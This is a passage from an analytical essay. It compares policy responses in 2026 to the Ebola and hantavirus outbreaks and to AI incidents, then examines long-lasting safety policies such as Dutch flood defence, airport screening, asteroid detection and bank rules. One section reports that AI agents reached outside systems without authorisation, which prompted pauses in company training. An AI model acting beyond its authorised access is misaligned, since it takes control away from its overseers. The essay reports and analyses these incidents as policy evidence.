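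Even so, after about six years, the American government stopped funding research whose funding Soares had cited as proof that the government couldn't learn from a pandemic. A commenter on his post had said that campaigners outside his circle normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, so Soares may have given up on the example too early.

Trump had ordered the new rules a year earlier, so the outbreaks of 2026 did not cause the ban. The ban came from an administration in which many officials blame a laboratory for COVID-19. The pandemic was still a political issue for these officials, even though most voters had stopped naming it as a national problem.

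#### Screening orders for DNA

The 2025 order also called for new rules on synthetic DNA, which took even longer. Laboratories can order DNA made to any sequence they specify, which could help someone assemble a dangerous virus. Under government policy since 5 November 2026, federally funded scientists must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. Both duties had been voluntary, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on an article in the journal *Science*. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days.

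Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Suppliers only have to check sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so a terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. The policy also does not cover machines that laboratories already own or customers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the rules to everyone else and that a suitable text already exists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for enforcement, but it has a lot to do in a short time and no assurance of extra money.

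DNA screening had more momentum than most biosecurity measures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this momentum to both parties' concern for national security, support from the industry, and incidents involving biosecurity. Companies that already pay to screen their orders have a reason to support the policy, because they gain if their competitors have to do the same. 王 reports that growing concern about AI helping people make pathogens also contributed. The policy is therefore partly a response to the AI risks that experts anticipated, rather than to that summer's AI incidents.

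### The outbreaks and what followed

In spring 2026, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship alarmed the public. Rodents usually spread hantaviruses, but the Andes strain can also pass between people. Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, thought hantavirus was less likely than Ebola to cause a pandemic. He noted that neither disease had an approved vaccine available and that many world leaders seemed surprised and unprepared. Dzau had co-chaired the G20's panel on pandemic finance, so he was also defending his own recommendations.

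The Ebola epidemic was much larger, exceeded only by the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. The Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, caused it. Existing tests failed to detect the virus, so it spread unnoticed for some time before the WHO declared an international emergency in May. Congo had 12,021 confirmed cases by late November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*. More than 6,000 people had died by the end of that month, according to AP's *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026).

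#### Money

Outside help improved the Ebola response. allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by United Nations agencies and their partners, reports that the number of laboratories able to test for the virus grew from two to more than two dozen, and that there were almost 2,000 treatment beds. New cases had halved in Bunia, one of the first cities affected, and several other early centres of the epidemic were under control. But Congo was still recording 400 to 500 new cases a week, and health workers were getting paid late.

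Jean Kaseya, head of the African Union's health agency, called the coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure", according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). More than 80% of new patients were people health workers had not identified as contacts of earlier patients. Money alone would not have solved this in a country at war. Fighting trapped one group of health workers in a maternity ward for more than a day.

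In November the WHO said the response would need another $1.576 billion over six months, more than the $1.4 billion the Pandemic Fund has granted in all its rounds to help countries prepare for outbreaks. Most of the new money would pay for the response rather than preparation, as the panic-and-neglect account predicts, though some of the laboratories and trained staff may remain useful afterwards.

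The American response was weaker than in 2014. In December of that year, Congress approved about $5.4 billion to fight Ebola. The West African epidemic had by then killed somewhat more people than the Congolese one had by the end of November 2026. There was no sign of a comparable law in 2026. One likely reason is that in 2014 two nurses had caught the virus in a Dallas hospital a few weeks before an election. By contrast, the cases outside Congo that The Rio Times listed in November 2026 were in Kenya and Nigeria. The administration had also closed USAID and left the WHO, so it had fewer ways to help.

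#### Staff and law

The White House pandemic office had been empty for about a year when, in early July, the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of it. She had previously worked at the Food and Drug Administration. The White House told NOTUS that she was there to help respond to several outbreaks, so the outbreaks probably prompted her appointment. But she was the only person in the office, and she was on loan from the health department. A former White House official said that nobody could run the office alone.

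The administration also brought Rachel Idowu back to the National Security Council to direct its work on biological emergencies. Idowu had worked extensively on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and former colleagues rated her highly. In July American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested government records partly because it couldn't tell which outbreak plan the administration was following. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* shows that in November Brenner was still in her post, but the position of US Coordinator for Global Health Security was vacant.

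Congress did not pass a new preparedness law, and the bill to renew the lapsed one came six months after the WHO's emergency declaration.

Dzau saw the familiar pattern of panic followed by neglect, but there was little sign of panic in Washington. It responded to a severe epidemic abroad with two appointments, a late bill, and much less money than for a similar epidemic twelve years earlier.

### How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents

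In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached outside systems without authorisation. The developers were the first to act, and OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. After another incident in September, it stopped other training and testing that let its most capable models use outside tools, and said it would resume when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

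A reader had suggested under Soares's post that companies might slow down without a change in policy, which was a good guess. Another reader had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. Its 7% probability looks too low after 2026, although a company's decision to pause doesn't show what most researchers think. The pauses were easier to arrange than public policy because the companies controlled the systems and had their own reasons to avoid another incident. No law required them to stop, and they could decide when to start again.

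On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It was still a change of direction for an administration that had spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development. But such an accord can easily lapse, as the Munich accord on AI and elections did.

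The United States also moved closer to China on AI. In February, the US delegation in New Delhi totally rejected global governance of AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Talks between two governments fall far short of global governance, and the announcement did not limit what either country can build.

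State legislatures went further than the federal government. Illinois adopted a law on auditing AI developers, and California's legislators considered several bills. The incidents may have helped these measures advance but probably didn't prompt them, since California's legislators have to introduce most bills by February and the main session in Illinois normally ends in May. Both states could also build on laws that California and New York had passed in 2025.

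The strongest new power went to the European Commission, which in August 2026 became able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the AI Act. This was soon after the first incidents became public, but legislators had set the date two years earlier. If they had waited for such incidents before starting work on the law, the Commission would have had nothing to enforce in 2026.

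### Comparing the responses

The table covers only measures that the events of 2026 seem to have caused or hastened, so it leaves out the virus-research ban, the DNA rules and the European fines.

| | Outbreaks | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | White House office restaffed about two months after the Ebola emergency began; renewal bill after six months | First training pauses within weeks; White House accord after about eleven weeks |
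| Money | International aid for the response; no sign of a large American preparedness fund | Little new public money; companies bore the cost of the pauses |
| Binding force | No new preparedness law | Pauses and accord voluntary; no duties from the dialogue with China |
| Expiry | WHO response plan runs until May 2027; Brenner on loan | Companies decide when pauses end; accord depends on their continued cooperation |

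The response to the AI incidents was faster and involved more senior people than the response to the outbreaks, but neither had produced a binding federal law by early autumn, when the White House accord and the talks with China were new. Both government responses also cost little. Appointing one official, signing a voluntary accord, banning research grants and telling DNA companies to check their orders all take hardly any public money. Similarly, in 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act but did not approve the $88.2 billion Biden had requested.

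Attention also returned for reasons other than the AI incidents. Trump's June AI order and the release of Fable 5, which the head of a think tank had credited with creating an opportunity for new policy, both came before the incidents were public. As in 2023, politicians seem to have reacted partly to what AI could do, as well as to harm it had already done. If so, attention to AI may keep returning as models improve, unlike attention to pandemics, which depends on outbreaks.

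### Which prediction fared better

Soares was right about pandemic preparedness but wrong, or at least premature, about virus research. The outbreaks of 2026 changed little in American preparedness, even though COVID-19 had struck only six years before. The research ban shows that a warning shot can change policy after several years if it creates a committed political group, though the change may not be the one most specialists would have put first. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, for example, criticised the ban and wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals' emergency planning. She called DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many.

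Barnett was right that politicians would pay attention to AI again as the technology improved, which is important evidence that the retreat of 2025 was not permanent. But he also expected regulation to tighten as capabilities grew, and federal regulation loosened first. Biden's order had required companies to report on their most powerful models, while the accord of September 2026 relied on promises from companies whose systems had by then caused real incidents. Judged by binding federal rules, Soares's prediction had been more accurate than Barnett's as of early October 2026.

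By ordinary standards, a European power to impose fines and several state laws on catastrophic risk amount to more than Soares led his readers to expect. His defenders might reply that none of these measures comes close to solving the problem he worries about, but by that standard almost no ordinary policy could count against him. Most of the work on the measures began before the incidents, so they are better evidence for Barnett's view that governments can act on expert warnings than for the hope that a warning shot will make them act.

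## Safety policies that lasted

Some safety policies have lasted long after the alarm that led to them faded. The Netherlands is still strengthening its dikes more than seventy years after its last great flood, and American airports still screen every passenger a quarter of a century after 11 September 2001. The United States spends far more on finding dangerous asteroids than it did in 2000, although no asteroid has caused a catastrophe in modern times. Most of the American bank rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis also remain, though Congress and regulators have loosened some of them.

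### Dutch flood defence

A North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-western Netherlands on the night of 31 January 1953. It killed 1,836 people there and more than 2,000 across the Netherlands, Belgium and Britain, according to CNN Portugal's *Os Países Baixos contra o mar* (2026). The Dutch government appointed a committee of experts within weeks, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958. Engineers finished the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, in 1997, forty-four years after the flood.

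Dutch law now sets safety standards for the country's main flood defences. By 2050, nobody living behind them should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year, or about 1 in 1,250 over an 80-year life. Each stretch of dike has its own standard, and the authorities that manage the dikes must regularly check whether it is met. If dikes are neglected, these checks therefore identify which ones fall below the legal standard, even if no water has come over them.

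These checks can increase the demand for work even without a disaster. In 2014 the government estimated that about 1,500 kilometres of defences needed strengthening. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported that the estimate had risen to about 2,000 kilometres because of better measurements and new climate information. It has since fallen to about 1,590 kilometres, of which some 1,400 still need strengthening.

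Regional water authorities and the infrastructure ministry each pay half the cost of Dutch dike upgrades, according to the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. The water authorities, some of them older than the Dutch state, have elected boards and collect their own tax. One of them, Hollandse Delta, will raise its tax by an average of 10% in 2027. Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026) reports that the authority will also postpone some work but give safety priority.

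The ministry's share comes from the Delta Fund, which is budgeted fourteen years ahead. The 2026 edition of Deltaprogramma, the programme's annual report, lists €1.9 billion for the fund that year and €27.3 billion up to 2039. Parliament can still change these sums, since it approves the fund's budget in a separate act each year. But a minister who wants to cut the fund has to do so in a document that shows the effect on later years.

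Even this policy shows some signs of weakening. The programme expects to have about €29 billion for its measures between 2015 and 2050, but expects them to cost about €38 billion. A year earlier the gap was €13 billion, and it shrank mainly because officials lowered their estimate of the work. The government reserved another €1 billion for dikes, but took it from money the programme was already counting on. It also did not fully compensate the fund for higher wages and prices. American grants to health departments lost much of their value after 2002 in the same way. The estimated cost of sixteen projects close to construction rose by about €415 million in one year, as much as the dike programme spends in a year.

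So far the work has continued. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that dike upgrades were generally on schedule for 2050. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts progress towards the flood-safety goal at 82%, but progress towards two newer goals, resilience to water shortages and a climate-proof layout of towns and countryside, at about 10%. The flood programme started decades earlier, so the difference alone proves little. But the newer goals are also much vaguer, and the next edition, Deltaprogramma (2026), still lists setting targets for water availability as a task.

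Fear of the sea doesn't seem to have kept the policy going. Co Verdaas, the government's commissioner for the programme, told CNN that the Dutch had trusted their engineers for so long that they had forgotten how vulnerable they were. But they have had reminders, such as the high rivers that forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes in 1995. Parliament put safety standards into law the following year. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that policy can last through long quiet periods, but not that it can last without any new scares.

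Verdaas now wants the country to raise its water spending from about 1% of national income to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The present total is just over €11 billion a year, most of it spent by local and regional authorities rather than the Delta Fund. His request followed a summer drought, and in Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) he said technology alone would no longer be enough. Some farmers would have to change what they grow, and some land would turn salty. Earlier generations mostly paid for safety through taxes, but these measures would impose large costs on particular groups, which could make opposition much stronger.

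### Aviation security

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and gave it a year to replace private airport screeners with federal ones. The agency hired more than 50,000 people. Its budget has grown from about $5 billion in the mid-2000s to roughly $11 billion, an increase of about a third after inflation.

Passengers pay a security fee on every ticket. It began in 2002 at $2.50 for each flight in a journey, and a 2013 law raised it to $5.60 per one-way trip, according to the consumer group Travelers United. TSA controls very little of this revenue, so the fee probably does less to protect the policy after people lose interest than fully earmarked money would. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that the fee raises more than $4 billion a year, but the agency can spend only $250 million of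 it directly, and only on certain security costs. About a third goes towards reducing the federal deficit. Congress decides how much TSA gets, as it does for agencies without a fee.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in March 2026, when TSA staff went unpaid during a government shutdown. Some people proposed paying them from the fee, but a budget expert told PolitiFact (2026) that the law did not allow it.

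The diversion may still have helped the fee survive. Congress has taken more than $13 billion from the fee since 2014 to offset other spending, according to Airports Council's *Airports Support SAFEGUARDS Act to Strengthen Aviation Security* (2026). Abolishing the fee would now leave a gap in the federal budget, which gives legislators a reason to keep it that is unrelated to terrorism. The Biden and Trump administrations both proposed ending the diversion, and a 2024 spending deal reduced it, as Bloomberg Government's *TSA to Get More 9/11 Security Fee Revenue Under Spending Bill* (2024) reported. Current law still allows the diversion to continue through 2027.

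Airports and travel companies are among the TSA's main defenders. They lobby for it to receive the whole passenger security fee because a shortage of screeners causes long queues within hours. Few safety programmes have beneficiaries who notice a shortage so quickly. If a health department stops testing for a rare virus, nobody may notice for years.

But people who notice the queue don't necessarily notice how well the screening works. In tests whose results leaked in 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The agency changed its leadership and procedures, and faced no serious risk of closure. Screening may not be the reason there hasn't been another attack like those of 2001, because airlines also fitted locked, reinforced cockpit doors and passengers became more willing to fight back. TSA's survival shows that a large organisation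 can keep its budget, but not that the country has stayed prepared.

Individual rules can last as long as the agency. In December 2001 a man tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes. TSA required passengers to take off their shoes from 2006 and dropped the rule only in July 2025. With a visible precaution like this, the greater worry is that it will be kept too long rather than neglected, because an official who relaxes it risks being blamed for the next attack, while travellers bear the inconvenience of keeping it.

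### Asteroid detection

Asteroid detection grew without a disaster in living memory to prompt it. Scientists argued from 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. By 2010 astronomers had located nearly all of the potentially hazardous ones, about 1,000, according to Dagle's *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, written for the National Space Society, an advocacy group.

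In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline and has still found fewer than half. The legal deadline seems to have done little by itself. Congress had not provided enough money to meet it, and in 2009 NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search.

The budget reached about $40 million in 2014. Spending was already rising when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, but the explosion probably contributed to the increase. NASA later began building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find asteroids the agency was missing. The project received $300 million for 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Much of that pays for construction,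 so spending should fall once the telescope is in orbit, and that would not be a sign of neglect.

In 2022, NASA requested $39.9 million for the asteroid-detecting telescope NEO Surveyor for 2023, 77% less than the $174.2 million it had planned, and delayed the launch by two years (SpacePolicyOnline, *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*). NASA had other missions to pay for, and a telescope that guards against a rare event was easy to put off. The National Space Society and the Planetary Society wrote jointly to the House committee responsible, which restored part of the money. These two small groups could make a difference because they were asking for little and had no organised opponents.

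In early 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, before better observations ruled out an impact. NASA's warning system worked, although The Space Review reported that officials in the new administration needed someone to explain what was going on. A few months later the administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes a hearing at which members of Congress worried about the asteroid programme.

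The proposal included $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor but would have cancelled missions to Venus. Congress rejected most of the cuts, giving NASA science $7.25 billion instead of the $3.9 billion requested. Dreier (2026) reports in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the administration asked for a similar cut, of 46%, the following year. Asteroid detection depends on these annual decisions, and no fee or long-term fund protects it.

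The asteroid case counts against the idea that only alarm produces preparedness. Experts persuaded governments with calculations, and funding increased even as surveys showed that the largest known asteroids posed no threat for the next century. But their argument was unusually easy to check, because astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, estimate how many are left and calculate each orbit decades ahead. Experts on pandemics and AI can't offer anything as precise.

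### Bank regulation

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, because the failure of a large bank can bring down others. These banks had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and undergo stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether they could survive a severe recession. They also had to plan how to close down safely.

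The rules raised capital at the biggest American banks from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% by the end of 2016, and it has stayed near that level. Unlike asteroid detection, bank regulation costs well-organised companies money, and they say it makes lending more expensive.

In May 2018 Trump signed a law that raised the threshold at which the stricter rules automatically apply to banks to $250 billion in assets. The law firm Shearman & Sterling called it "not a wholesale repeal" in *First Major Dodd Frank Reform Bill* (2018). Congress kept the main rules for the largest banks and let the Federal Reserve decide which ones to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. Supporters described the changes as targeted relief, and opponents described them as a needless gift to large, profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic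 Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018).

A change of government helped the law pass but can't fully explain it. The Senate vote was 67 to 31 (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*), so a substantial number of Democrats supported it. Smaller and regional banks, which have customers in every state, had complained about the rules for years. Eight years after the crisis legislation, politicians could help them at little risk. Organised opposition probably supplied the proposal, and fading attention probably made it safe to vote for.

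Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, which put it between the old threshold and the new one. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and gentler supervision had contributed. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because the stress tests of those years barely covered rising interest rates. Congress did not restore the old threshold. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements that summer but backed down under heavy lobbying, and in late 2025 they loosened a separate limit on borrowing by the largest banks.

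Bank regulators are unusually well protected from budget cuts. The Federal Reserve pays its own costs from its income, and banks pay fees to the agency that insures deposits. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve so that opponents couldn't cut its funding in the annual budget. This protected the bureau from neglect for more than a decade, but in 2025 a determined majority in Congress changed the law and cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

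### Which features recur

| | Dutch floods | Aviation | Asteroids | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked revenue | Yes, in part: a local tax and a long-term fund | Mostly in name | No | Yes, for the regulators |
| Legal standard with a deadline | Yes, by 2050 | Early deadlines for screening | Yes, but NASA missed it | Standards, but no final deadline |
| Organisation that depends on the task | Yes | Yes | Only a small office in NASA | Yes, in part |
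| Beneficiaries who notice its absence | Rarely, before a flood | Yes, within hours | No | Rarely, before a crisis |
| Low cost to organised interests | Mostly, until now | Yes | Yes | No |

Low cost to organised interests is the explanation that best fits the four outcomes. In the first three cases, most of the money came from taxpayers, passengers and NASA's budget, and nobody organised effectively against the policy. Banks organised against the fourth policy, the only one that Congress deliberately cut back. This pattern is close to what Patashnik's theory of lasting reforms would predict.

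Earmarked revenue matters less to a policy's survival than its reputation suggests. Asteroid detection grew without any, and TSA would probably have survived without its fee. Such revenue seems to help against small annual cuts, but only if the agency doing the work controls the money, as the Dutch water authorities do and TSA does not.

Setting a standard with a deadline worked for Dutch flood protection but not for asteroid detection. The Dutch standard came with a fund, a separate tax and organisations that must report on every dike, while NASA had an order from Congress and a few million dollars. Regular inspections may be the useful feature, because they show which work is overdue even when the danger is distant.

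Of these policies, only aviation security protects people who would quickly notice if it were gone. Dikes and asteroid surveys protect people who seldom think about them, so a policy can last without being visible every day. This is mildly encouraging for pandemic preparedness, which is just as hard to see.

### What four survivors can't show

These cases were chosen because they lasted, so a feature they share may have had nothing to do with their survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 safety policies have their own agency. If 45 of those 60 survive, and 30 of the other 40 do, the survival rate is 75% in both groups, so having an agency makes no difference. But 60% of the survivors have an agency, so someone who looked only at survivors could easily conclude that agencies help policies last.

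Examining policies that failed gives some protection against this mistake. The Civil Aeronautics Board existed only to regulate airlines, but Congress abolished it. Australia's carbon price raised revenue but lasted only two years. The beneficiaries of American clean-energy credits noticed at once that they were about to lose money, but most lost it anyway. None of these features is enough alone, and some aren't necessary. The Pandemic Fund still makes grants although it relies on voluntary contributions, and Europe's emissions trading system survived despite its cost to industry.

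Survival is also less remarkable than the claim about decay implies. In the Niskanen Center discussion, the cited chance that an American programme ends or changes substantially is 4 to 5% a year. At that rate, a programme has a 60 to 66% chance of getting through its first ten years without either happening (0.95¹⁰ to 0.96¹⁰). Four safety policies that lasted a decade should therefore be easy to find, whatever their design.

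A better study would start from disasters rather than from policies, list every reform that followed, and record each one's initial funding and legal form. It would then count how many were still working ten or twenty years later. No such study seems to exist for a large set of post-disaster reforms, so we can't compare their survival rate with that of ordinary programmes. Nohrstedt and colleagues did not track whether particular reforms lasted.

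The asteroid case in particular is a limited model because it costs so little. The $300 million for NEO Surveyor in 2026 is 2% of the extra $15 billion a year that the G20's panel wanted for pandemics. NEO Surveyor's funding is closer to the budget of the British AI institute, which also imposes little on companies.
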